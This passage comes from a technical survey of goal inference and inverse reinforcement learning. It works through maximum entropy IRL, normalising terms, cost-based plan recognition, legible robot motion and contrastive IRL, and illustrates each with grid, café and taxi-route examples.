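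A goal's score is therefore the demonstrator's return minus the soft value of their starting point. If nearly every path from there satisfies the goal, the soft value is high, and satisfying the goal adds little to the score. When each step has a cost and one route has a much lower total cost than the rest, the soft value is close to minus the cost of that route, which leads to simpler formulas based on path costs.

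Wantlin and colleagues describe $Z_g$ as a notion of the average reward over all possible trajectories, which a demonstration has to beat to count in favour of the goal. This works well for the doormat: dividing each $Z_g$ by the 100 possible paths gives 0.5 and 0.01, the shares of paths that satisfy each goal. But the average is of exponentiated returns, so a few very good paths can dominate it. If the doormat has a return of 10 and the other 99 cells have 0, the average return is 0.1, while the logarithm of the average exponentiated return is 5.4. (Wantlin and colleagues consider $Z_g$ too difficult to estimate, so contrastive IRL learns to infer goals from sampled trajectories instead.)

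The soft value also explains how this model differs from the one in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, which scores each action by the value of the *best* way to continue. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share their first stretch and split later. If each action's probability depends only on the best continuation, the driver takes each branch half the time, so the separate path has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two have 25 per cent each. In the maximum entropy model, the branch with two paths has a soft value higher by $\log 2$, so the driver takes it twice as often and each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

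Ziebart and colleagues prefer equal probabilities because the alternative makes paths through places with many branches less probable, so the best path may not be the most probable.

### Observed visits minus expected visits

The same normalising term gives a rule for learning a reward from scratch. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$, and let $f(\tau)$ be the totals of those features along a trajectory. With deterministic dynamics, the log-probability of the trajectory is $\theta^\top f(\tau) - \log Z(\theta)$. To make the demonstration more probable, the observer needs to know how this changes with $\theta$. The derivative of the first part is $f(\tau)$, and that of the second is

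$$\nabla_\theta \log Z(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')}f(\tau')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(\tau')\big]$$

since $e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')}/Z(\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to $\tau'$. The whole rule is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau\mid\theta)=f(\tau)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(\tau')\big]$$

The observer compares the observed feature totals with the totals predicted from the current reward, and raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often than predicted. If each state has its own feature, the totals are visit counts. Learning stops when the predicted counts equal the observed ones.

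Suppose the island family's ten round trips over the bridge are five to the school, two to shop A, and one to each of three other shops. A model with all weights at zero predicts two trips to each of the five destinations.

| Place | Observed visits | Predicted at first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| School | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Shop A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shops B, C and D, each | 1 | 2 | −1 |

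The bridge has the highest count, but its weight doesn't change because any plan would involve the same number of crossings. The school's weight rises until the model predicts five trips, when a visit to the school is worth $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ more than a visit to shop B. An observer can therefore get the information they need from visit counts if they compare them with the expected counts.

The comparison depends on which alternatives the model includes. If the family could also have stayed at home on each of the ten occasions, the zero-weight model predicts only 16.7 crossings, and the bridge's weight goes up along with the school's. The record then can't show whether the family likes the bridge or the mainland, because every trip involved both.

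The comparison also favours the right state in the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$. The demonstrator makes 67 per cent of its visits to $s_1$, against 80 per cent for someone choosing at random, so its share is 13 points lower there and 13 points higher at the goal. The baseline here is the model's prediction of behaviour in the same world, which changes as the model learns, whereas FB's averaging method uses its training data as the baseline.

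To compute the expected visits, Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end to find $Z$ at every state. The ratios of these values give the probability of each action. They then work forwards from the starting state, spreading probability over the states according to those actions, and add up the time spent in each state. This takes far less computation than listing every path. In an endless task, the algorithm approximates the result by stopping after a large fixed number of steps.

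*Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition* (Gupta, 2021) describes a later method, f-IRL, that also adjusts a reward until the learner's distribution over states matches the demonstrator's. It could learn from a single demonstration. The learned reward also worked after the robot's body changed. A simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs used it to learn to crawl forward, with a very different gait from the healthy robot's.

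### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the learning rule on location data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each with features such as speed limit, road type and number of lanes, and the model also counted turns. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off these features in the same way wherever they are going, so one set of weights could be learned from trips to many destinations. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from the start and end points.

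| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over single actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL did best, but most of its lead over the travel-time model came from learning the drivers' preferences, which the other methods also did. Normalising over whole paths instead of single actions raised the share of the route matched by 1.5 percentage points. For speed, the researchers computed $Z$ over a fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of all paths, so the comparison doesn't test the full sum.

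Weights that predict routes well may still be poor at identifying destinations. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, point out that Bayes' rule is exact only if the trajectory model is correct, and that a model fitted to limited data can make large errors about goals. They therefore train the weights to maximise the probability of the true goal. Each update uses the observed and expected features under every candidate goal, weighted by that goal's current probability under the model. In a task where people reached for objects, this method gave the true goal as much probability after half of the movement as ordinary training did after 70 per cent. The new objective can have several local peaks, so the result depends on where the search starts. They suggest starting from the weights found by ordinary training,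 so that the final weights can't do worse than these on the training data.

### Sorting past attempts by task

A robot learning many tasks can apply the same calculation to its own past behaviour. An attempt that fails at one task may be a good example of another, so the robot can relabel it and learn from it. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) treats this relabelling as goal inference, in which the robot infers which task would make the attempt look like good behaviour.

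Assigning each attempt to the task on which it scored highest tends to assign everything to the easiest task. Suppose two attempts have returns of 10 and 8 on task 1, and 1 and 4 on task 2. Both score higher on task 1. If these are the only two possible attempts, $\log Z$ is 10.13 for task 1 and 4.05 for task 2.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 1, minus $\log Z$ | Task 2, minus $\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
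| First attempt | 10 | 1 | −0.13 | −3.05 |
| Second attempt | 8 | 4 | −2.13 | −0.05 |

After the subtraction, the odds favour task 2 for the second attempt by about 8 to 1, because that attempt's return of 8 on task 1 was low for that task.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that choosing labels this way brings the collection of tasks and attempts as close as relabelling can to what an ideal learner would produce. They also show that a common shortcut, relabelling each attempt with the state it ended in, is the special case where the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere other than the goal. Each attempt then satisfies exactly one goal, so $Z_g$ doesn't affect which label is chosen. It matters only when one attempt can satisfy several goals, as on the doormat.

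In practice, the researchers estimate $Z$ from the other examples in a small batch of past experience. A task therefore counts as easy if the robot's own recent behaviour scores well on it, even if most possible trajectories would not. They tested the method on six simulated goal-reaching tasks, including ones with a walking robot, a finger that turns a knob and two robot arms. It always learned at least as fast as relabelling with the final state, with a later state or at random. In two tasks with very rare rewards, it was the only method that learned anything.

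Random relabelling was still a strong competitor once the researchers tuned the amount of training per step, and it beat final-state relabelling on some tasks. So part of the benefit of relabelling may come from reusing data, whatever the labels. Relabelling every example often worked worse than relabelling none, so the researchers kept the original task for half of the examples.

Another test is closer to observing an expert. The researchers removed the task labels from demonstrations of several tasks, inferred the tasks, and then trained a policy by behavioural cloning with the inferred task as an input. They used 1,000 demonstrations each for a running robot and a four-legged robot, and 900 demonstrations of nine tasks for a robot arm at a desk. In all three cases, the policy performed much better than one cloned without task labels, which did no better than acting at random.

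They also tested $Z$ by adding a constant to the reward of one of the running robot's tasks. Without $Z$, the method assigned too many demonstrations to that task, and the cloned policy performed poorly. With $Z$, the constant had no effect. In principle, this follows from the algebra. If each of 100 steps gains 0.1, every trajectory's exponentiated return grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and $Z$ grows by the same factor, so the change cancels. The test shows how badly unnormalised scores can fail, but the researchers created the imbalance themselves, and natural differences in difficulty are less simple than an added constant. For example, multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't cancel in the same way, because it also makes mistakes less likely under the model.

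### When luck counts as choice

Suppose a café gives each customer a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a prize. Someone who could have walked past goes in, buys a coffee and wins, and we want to infer whether they came for the coffee or the prize. Achieving the goal has a return of 5, and any other outcome has a return of 0. The path formula gives "buy and win" a probability of 0.001 if the person wants coffee and 0.069 if they want the prize, which makes the odds 70 to 1 that they came for the prize.

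This absurd result occurs because the formula weights whole trajectories by their return, including the parts that nobody controls. If the customer's goal is the prize, the formula gives them a 13 per cent chance of winning instead of 0.1 per cent, as though wanting the prize improved the odds. Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula for random worlds as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Their road network was deterministic, so the problem didn't arise.

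Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the principle to deal with information that arrives over time. Each choice may depend only on what the demonstrator knows when making it. The soft value then averages over chance and applies the exponential only to actions:

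$$Q_g(s,a)=r_g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_g(s'),\qquad V_g(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,Q_g(s,a)}$$

The probability of an action under goal $g$ is $\exp(Q_g(s,a)-V_g(s))$. For someone who wants the prize, buying a coffee is worth only 0.005, so they buy one about half the time. Someone who wants coffee buys one 99 per cent of the time. Buying a coffee therefore favours coffee over the prize as the goal by 2 to 1, and winning the prize doesn't change that ratio.

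Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory shows what has changed:

$$\log\prod_t\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-V_g(s_0)-\sum_t\Big(V_g(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V_g(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

The first two terms are the return and the soft value of the start, as before. The formula then subtracts the last sum, which measures luck, or how much better each outcome was than the demonstrator could have expected. This sum is zero in a deterministic world.

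The distinction also affects how to compute $Z_g$. Eysenbach and colleagues state that $\log Z_g$ equals the best return any policy can achieve, including the bonus for randomness. They don't restrict this claim to deterministic worlds. In the café, $\log Z_g$ for the prize is 0.76, but the best return a customer can achieve is 0.70, because no policy can improve the odds of the draw.

### When many paths are nearly the same

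A second difficulty remains even without chance, because $Z_g$ depends on how many alternatives the observer counts. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who can go left or right around an obstacle, with both routes equally good. The model predicts that they go left half the time. If the observer adds two more routes on the right that barely differ from the existing one, the predicted probability of going left falls to a quarter, although the person's situation has hardly changed.

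Their alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each path by the number of paths like it:

$$p(\tau)\propto\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\int s\big(\phi(\tau),\tau'\big)\,d\tau'}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the path's return, and $s$ measures how similar its features $\phi(\tau)$ are to those of another path $\tau'$. Three nearly identical paths then get roughly the same total weight as one path.

To see which model fits people better, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left route, a right route and a poor route through an obstacle on a grid, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group, of 37 people, could also choose from two more routes on the right, and 41 per cent went left. From the first group's choices, the standard model had predicted 23 per cent for the second group, while LESS had predicted 47.5 per cent.

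The result differs significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from that of LESS. With only 37 participants, the true share could plausibly be between about 25 and 56 per cent, so the study is better evidence against the standard model than for LESS in particular. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. They chose from a handful of drawn routes, whereas someone walking through a room has a continuous range of paths.

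Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. Such an arm has too many possible movements to list, so the observer has to estimate the normalising term from a random sample. The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples and checked whether the answers agreed. From one demonstration in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers with samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more.

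When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the standard model. They suggest this is because the standard model learns most from demonstrations with few similar alternatives, which a pool of twelve is likely to include. If those demonstrations all support the same reward, the model's answer is stable, but it may be wrong. The test can't show whether it is, because it measured agreement between samples and the participants' true preferences were unknown.

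The doormat example has the same problem, because the odds of 50 to 1 come from counting every cell in the left half as a separate option. If the 49 bare cells count as a single option, because nobody cares which patch of floor they stand on, $Z_g$ for the left half falls from 50 to 2, and the odds in favour of the doormat fall to 2 to 1. This implies that someone with no interest in the doormat stops on it half the time, which is hard to believe if they stop wherever they happen to be, but more reasonable if they first decide between mat and floor and then pick a spot. $Z_g$ therefore depends on how people choose among similar options, and the observer has to settle that before calculating it.

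## Difficulty measured as the cost of a path

When one route to a goal has a much lower cost than the others, an observer can use that cost in place of the soft value. An ordinary route planner can then calculate how large a detour the demonstrator's path would have been for each goal. A small detour is evidence for a goal, however far away the goal is.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, applied this idea to a person who watches a robot arm and guesses which object it is reaching for. Let $C(\tau)$ be the cost of the trajectory so far, $s_t$ the position it has reached, and $c^*(s,g)$ the lowest possible cost of getting from $s$ to $g$. Their formula is then

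$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\frac{\exp\big(-C(\tau)-c^*(s_t,g)\big)}{\exp\big(-c^*(s_0,g)\big)}$$

The denominator plays the role of $Z_g$. The detour is the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. For each goal, the planner has to find two lowest-cost paths, one from the start and one from the current position.

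### Three steps east

Suppose someone starts at square (0,0) of a grid and can move north, south, east or west at a cost of 1 per step. Goal A is at (2,2) and goal B is at (10,0). The person takes three steps east.

| Goal | Cost so far | Cheapest way on | Total | Cheapest way from the start | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With equal priors, B leads by $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. An observer who forgets to subtract the cost of reaching each goal from the start compares totals of 6 for A and 10 for B, so A leads by $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, even though the person has just walked past the turning for A. A leads only because it is near. The same method would have put A ahead by about 400 to 1 before the person had moved.

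The cost so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels, and the odds depend only on where the person started and where they are now. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, suggest using this in an airport, where the entrances and boarding gates are known in advance. A security system could compute the most probable gate for every spot in the terminal beforehand, then monitor only the spots where that gate is one of interest. The drawback is that the formula does not account for the route. Someone who walks to A, looks around and returns to the start is back at even odds between A and B, although most observers would by then doubt that A was the goal.

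### With the observed steps or without them

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, use a different baseline. They compare the cheapest plan for a goal that includes the observed actions $O$ with the cheapest plan that doesn't:

$$\Delta(g,O)=c(g,O)-c(g,\bar O),\qquad p(O\mid g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta(g,O)}}$$

If reaching a goal would cost more without the observed actions, $\Delta$ is negative and the actions are good evidence for that goal. The planner again solves two problems per goal, but each now has a condition. To impose it, Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning problem for each observed action. A marker switches on only when the agent performs its action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner then finds the lowest-cost way to reach the goal with the last marker on, and again with it off. Any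 planner for worlds where the outcome of every action is certain can do this without modification, whether the task is walking, delivering parcels or stacking blocks.

Their earlier method kept only the goals for which a lowest-cost plan contained the observed actions, so a single wasted step could rule out every goal. In one example, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals, and its route fits no shortest path to any of them. The new formula still ranks the goals. After six steps, reaching goal A by the observed route costs 3.2 units more than it had to, and reaching goal C only 0.8 more, so C is more probable.

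The accuracy of the inference depends on the planner, because any error in estimating a plan's cost carries over into $\Delta$. In one test, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that always finds the lowest-cost plan, the true word was always among the most probable, but when the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, six words tied for first on average. Each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but with half of the actions visible, the true word ranked first only 54 per cent of the time.

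In the grid example, avoiding the person's first three squares would add two steps to the journey to B, so $\Delta$ is $-2$ for B and 2 for A. The table shows the odds in favour of B after each step, with $\beta=1$.

| Steps east | Detour from the cheapest path | With and without the observed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | Even | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 49 to 1 |

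The methods differ at first because someone heading for B must start by going east, while someone heading for A could equally well go north. Ramírez and Geffner chose their baseline to capture this. Masters and Sardina prove that, for navigation, the two cost differences disagree only when every lowest-cost path to a goal contains the observations. They tested both formulas on room layouts and maps from a computer game. The special case never arose in the randomly generated problems, and in the room layouts Ramírez and Geffner's formula took roughly 5 to 14 times as long.

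When Masters and Sardina set up the special case by hand, with three goals, the one straight ahead got a probability of 34.2 per cent instead of 33.3. They conclude that the choice of baseline hardly matters, but this conclusion depends on $\beta$. In their example, the path to that goal costs 10 with the observed steps and 12 without them, so at $\beta=1$ the goal's probability would be 47 per cent. They also object that the formula breaks down in a corridor with only one route, where avoiding the observations has an infinite cost. This happens because their version of the equation divides infinity by infinity. In the form given above, the likelihood is 1.

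Both methods look only at the best path of each kind and ignore how many there are. Six shortest paths lead to A, and only one of them begins with two steps east. If a person heading for A picks among the six at random, those two steps have a probability of 1/6, and B should already lead by 6 to 1. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge the problem with a similar case: if only one of four equally cheap plans contains the observed actions, their formula gives those actions a probability of one half instead of one quarter. The shortcut works best when one plan is much cheaper than the others, and on an open grid that is seldom true. (Counting every path isn't an easy way out. At $\beta=1$ on an endless grid, the number of paths nearly quadruples with each extra step while the weight of each falls only by a factor of 2.7, so $Z_g$ is infinite.)

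### Effort as evidence of value

So far, we have subtracted cost so that a distant goal isn't at a disadvantage. But people can usually choose whether to pursue a goal at all, so accepting a high cost is evidence that they value the goal. The wedding guest's long flight, for example, is good evidence of how much they wanted to be there.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) call the everyday version of this reasoning *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. In their account, people assume that others choose whatever offers the greatest reward minus cost. Someone who passes up a nearby apple to get an orange from across the room almost certainly prefers oranges, but someone who takes the apple may have chosen it only because it was closer.

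This changes the meaning of equal priors in the grid example. Let $R_g$ be the value of goal $g$ to the person, in units of steps, and suppose they choose their goal by the softmax rule with $\beta=1$. The prior is then proportional to $\exp(R_g-c^*(s_0,g))$. When the observer multiplies it by the likelihood, the cost from the start cancels:

$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto\exp\big(R_g-C(\tau)-c^*(s_t,g)\big)$$

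The 55 to 1 lead for A that looked like a mistake is therefore correct if the observer knows that the person values A and B equally and was free to choose between them. Such a person would hardly ever set out for B, which takes six more steps to reach. To start from equal priors, the observer has to believe either that B is worth six steps more to the person than A, or that something other than distance decided the goal, such as an instruction from an employer. If the person does go all the way to B, the observer should conclude that B is probably worth at least six steps more to them than A.

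Infants seem to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that jumped over barriers to reach two others. For the first, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one, and for the second, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, reaching the first is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and reaching the second is worth between 2 and 3. The infants then watched the character choose between the two with no barrier in the way. They looked longer when it went to the one it had worked less hard to reach, which suggests that they hadn't expected this choice.

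The character had reached both companions equally often, so a visit count could not have distinguished them. The result also held in two further experiments that replaced the barriers with slopes of different steepness and gaps of different widths, which makes it less likely that the infants had merely linked one companion with high jumps. However, looking time is an indirect measure. It shows which outcome surprised the infants, but not whether they had formed their expectations by weighing costs against rewards.

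### Costs depend on the demonstrator

The costs in these formulas have to be the demonstrator's own, because a flight of stairs that delays a runner by a few seconds closes the route to a wheelchair user. Suppose the person uses a wheelchair and a kerb separates the bottom row of the grid from the rest, with a single ramp at (3,0). Their lowest-cost path to A is then three squares east, two north up the ramp and one back west, which takes six steps instead of four. The table compares an observer who knows this with one who assumes that the person can cross the kerb anywhere.

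| What the person has done | Observer who knows about the wheelchair | Observer who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps east | Even | B by 7.4 to 1 |
| Then one step north | A by 7.4 to 1 | Even |
| Then another step north | A by 55 to 1 | A by 7.4 to 1 |

The mistaken observer treats the way to the ramp as a detour, and the error multiplies the odds in favour of B by 7.4 at every stage. In this case the later steps are enough to correct it. If the person stops at the foot of the ramp because it is icy, the observer will keep thinking the person wanted B.

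A false belief about the world has the same effect as a physical limit. For the driver at the crossroads, a left turn multiplied the odds that they were going to the hospital by about 8. If the driver wrongly believes that the right-hand road is closed, they would turn left for either destination, so the turn is not evidence for either one. The observer therefore needs to know what the driver believes about the roads, even if those beliefs are wrong.

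Observers can sometimes infer a demonstrator's abilities from behaviour in the same way they infer goals. If a demonstrator who chooses well doesn't take an available lower-cost path, something must have stopped them. But an action that someone never takes may be impossible for them or just unnecessary. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, study this problem with two simulated robots that carry an object together. One robot has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns too slowly. A helper watches the pair, then must replace the healthy robot on a new task with obstacles.

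The helper knows the goal and uses Bayes' rule to infer the fault. For each candidate fault, it predicts how both robots would act if they chose by a softmax rule, and it raises the probability of the faults for which its predictions best match their actions. The healthy robot's actions matter because it compensates for its partner. If one robot can't turn left, the other may have to swing wide. In the setting with two fixed robot arms and 172 candidate faults, the error (the share of wrong entries in the description of the fault) was 0.019 when the helper watched both robots for eight demonstrations, and 0.043 when it watched only the faulty one. With mobile arms and 475 candidates, the errors were 0.009 and 0.042. In the simplest setting, where the robots push the two ends of a rod, the healthy robot's actions helped only when there were one or two demonstrations.

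The table shows how often the pair then completed the new tasks.

| What the helper relies on | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true fault | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| The inferred fault | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| No information about the fault | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Behavioural cloning of the healthy robot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 27 attempts, so the helper had only one or two fewer successes per setting when it inferred the fault than when it was given the fault. Knowing what a partner can do clearly helped a great deal here. But the conditions were favourable: the simulated robots followed the model of choice that the helper assumed, the true fault was on the helper's list, and there were only three faults to identify in each setting. The helper also didn't have to infer what the robots were trying to do. An observer who knows neither the goal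 nor the ability has a harder problem, because in the kerb example the same three steps east fit both a walker who wants B and a wheelchair user who wants A.

### Paths meant for an observer

All these formulas assume that the demonstrator only wants to arrive. Someone who also wants an observer to understand them may take a different path. Dragan and colleagues call a motion *predictable* if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. They score legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal $g^*$ over the motion:

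$$\text{legibility}(\tau)=\frac{\int_0^T p(g^*\mid\tau_{0:t})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

Here $\tau_{0:t}$ is the part of the motion up to time $t$, and $T$ is the time of arrival. The factor $(T-t)$ gives more weight to early moments, when a clue helps the observer most. The planner therefore has to search for a path that has a low cost and also leads the observer to infer the correct goal.

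On the original grid without the kerb, a person who wants A can go east twice and then north twice, or north twice and then east twice. Both paths take four steps. If the person goes east first, A's probability is 0.50 after each of the first two steps and 0.88 after the third. If they go north first, it is 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. Weighting the steps by the time remaining gives a legibility of 0.56 for east first and 0.93 for north first, so in this case the person can make their goal clearer without taking any extra steps.

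Making a goal clear often requires a less efficient path. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups standing side by side can make its choice clearer by curving away from the other cup, although the straight path is shorter and more predictable. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that clarity and predictability can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had novices judge a robot's motions and found that departing from the expected path made its intent clearer up to a point, after which the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the goal. Their planner therefore keeps the motion within a set distance of what an observer would expect.

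People adjust their paths for observers without any training. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had 59 participants move through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. For the others, the bonus depended on how well a partner did on the task after seeing their moves without being told the goal. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right-hand corner. Moving right first could lead to either goal, while moving up first ruled out the corner. For the two goals where the direction of approach mattered, participants whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. Participants with partners favoured the clearer path even though entering the goal would have revealed it anyway.

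In a second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of white tiles and tiles in three other colours. Each of the three colours was either safe, which lost participants no points, or dangerous, which lost them 2. Participants who were showing went out of their way to step on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes circled between two safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other participants. Someone inferring rewards from visit counts would therefore conclude that the safe colours were rewarded, although they were worth the same as the white tiles.

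A standard IRL algorithm nevertheless recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. Ho and colleagues helped it by allowing only the finish tile to have a positive reward, which ruled out the inference that people enjoyed the tiles they circled. The cost-difference formulas would have failed to capture the message for a different reason: a loop adds the same cost under every goal and brings the demonstrator back to the same place, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

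Machines can benefit from clearer demonstrations too. The ordinary robot teachers that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained gave demonstrations that fitted both of two possible goals in 64 per cent of situations, compared with 9 per cent for teachers rewarded for making their goal clear. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary learner inferred the right goal 31 per cent of the time from the ordinary teacher and 50 per cent from the clear one. With 1,000 demonstrations, the gap narrowed to 75 per cent against 80 per cent.

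An observer also learns more from a path when they know the demonstrator is trying to make their goal clear. Under the detour formula, two steps east favour neither A nor B. But a teacher who wanted to show that they were going to A would have gone north, so the same two steps from a teacher are evidence for B. If the observer wrongly assumes that the person is teaching, they will treat the steps as evidence for B when they are not.

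## Learning to infer goals by practising them

The path-cost formulas need a planner that can find the optimal route to every candidate goal, and few planners can do this quickly for something like a four-legged robot. An observer can instead learn to infer goals from enough recordings of behaviour, each labelled with its goal. A machine that can act in the same world can make these recordings itself by picking a goal, trying to reach it and storing the attempt. Contrastive IRL, which Wantlin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, relies on this idea.

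### Practising before watching

The machine trains without rewards or demonstrations, by repeating these steps:

- *Choosing a goal.* The machine keeps a store of the states it has visited. It estimates how common each one is by placing a small bell curve on every stored state and adding up the curves, then aims for the state with the lowest total. This rule, GoalKDE, makes it practise reaching places it has rarely been.
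- *Practising.* The current policy tries to reach the goal, and the machine adds the trajectory to the store. Several hundred simulated copies do this at once.
- *Training the critic.* A network called the critic learns how likely each action is to lead to a given state later on.
- *Training the policy.* The goal-conditioned policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly for its goal, with a small bonus for keeping its choices random.
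- *Training the inference network.* Another network learns to name the goal from the states and actions of an attempt.

Given a demonstration, the inference network estimates the expert's goal and the policy pursues it. Neither needs further training, which is why the paper's title calls the imitation "zero-shot".

The name "contrastive" comes from the way the critic learns. Given a stored state and action, the critic has to pick out a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt from among states that came from other attempts. With enough training, its output $f$ satisfies

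$$e^{f(s,a,g)}=\frac{p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)}{p_\gamma(g)}$$

The numerator is the share of discounted future time that the agent spends in $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the denominator is the share of $g$ among all the future states in the store. Suppose a driver spends 30 per cent of future time at the station after a right turn, 20 per cent after a left turn and 5 per cent overall. The ratios are then 6 and 4, so the policy turns right. FB's forward and backward maps learn almost the same ratio, but they have to work for every possible reward, whereas contrastive IRL only has to work for goals.

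### How practice accounts for easy goals

The inference network never calculates the normalising term $Z_g$, but its training examples already reflect it. In the room with 100 cells, suppose the machine makes 1,000 attempts to be in the left half and 1,000 to be on the doormat, and always succeeds. The attempts at the left half end all over its 50 cells, so only about 20 of them end on the doormat. Of the 1,020 attempts that end there, 1,000 had the doormat as their goal. When an attempt ends on the doormat, a network trained on these records will therefore give a 98 per cent probability, or odds of 50 to 1, that the doormat was the goal, which matches the calculation using $Z_g$.

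Practising each goal removes the need to divide by $Z_g$. Each attempt produces exactly one trajectory, so for any goal, the shares of attempts that produce each trajectory add up to one. Attempts at an easy goal can produce many different trajectories, so only a small share of them match any particular recording.

This works only if the machine picks the goal before it makes the trajectory. If it made the trajectory first and then listed the goals that trajectory satisfies, every attempt ending on the doormat would count equally for both goals.

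Practice also gives a sensible answer when luck is involved. In the café with the prize draw, the formula for whole trajectories made a win strong evidence that the customer had come for the prize. A machine that practises there can't improve its chance of winning, so it will win about once per thousand coffees under either goal. A network trained on its records therefore won't treat a win as evidence of the goal.

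### The proof and its conditions

Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method infers the correct distribution over the expert's goals. Since the goal determines the reward, maximum entropy IRL only has to match the expert's trajectories under each goal, averaged over the prior $p(g)$. If the expert and the model share the same prior, the mismatch splits into a mismatch in which trajectories occur and a mismatch in which goal lies behind each one.

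The standard way to fit a network $q_\xi(g\mid\tau)$ to the true posterior would require the probability of each trajectory under each goal, and therefore $Z_g$. The proof avoids this by switching to a loss that needs only samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g),\;\tau\sim p^*(\tau\mid g)}\big[\log q_\xi(g\mid\tau)\big]$$

Here $p^*(\tau\mid g)$ is the distribution of trajectories from an ideal maximum entropy agent with goal $g$. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the goal that produced each trajectory. The true posterior minimises this loss, so a flexible enough network with enough data will learn it. If the network can't represent the posterior, the switch matters because the two losses lead to different approximations.

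The proof requires the demonstrator to follow the maximum entropy model, with as much randomness as the practising agent. In the experiments the randomness bonus was 0.00001, which corresponds to $\beta = 100{,}000$ in the softmax choice model. A fully trained agent with this bonus makes almost no deliberate mistakes. After a single left turn at the crossroads, a network that learned only from such drivers would assign near-certain probability to the hospital, although real drivers bound for the station sometimes turn left.

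The policy must also have finished training, so that its attempts are samples from $p^*(\tau\mid g)$. In practice the policy and the inference network train together, and the store also holds attempts from when the policy was less skilled. Even a perfect policy would produce these samples only in a world without luck, because the proof uses the same trajectory formula that fails in the café example. The two-state example that Wantlin and colleagues use against FB involves luck, so their proof doesn't strictly cover it. This is mainly a fault in the proof, since sampling from real practice handles luck better than the formula does.

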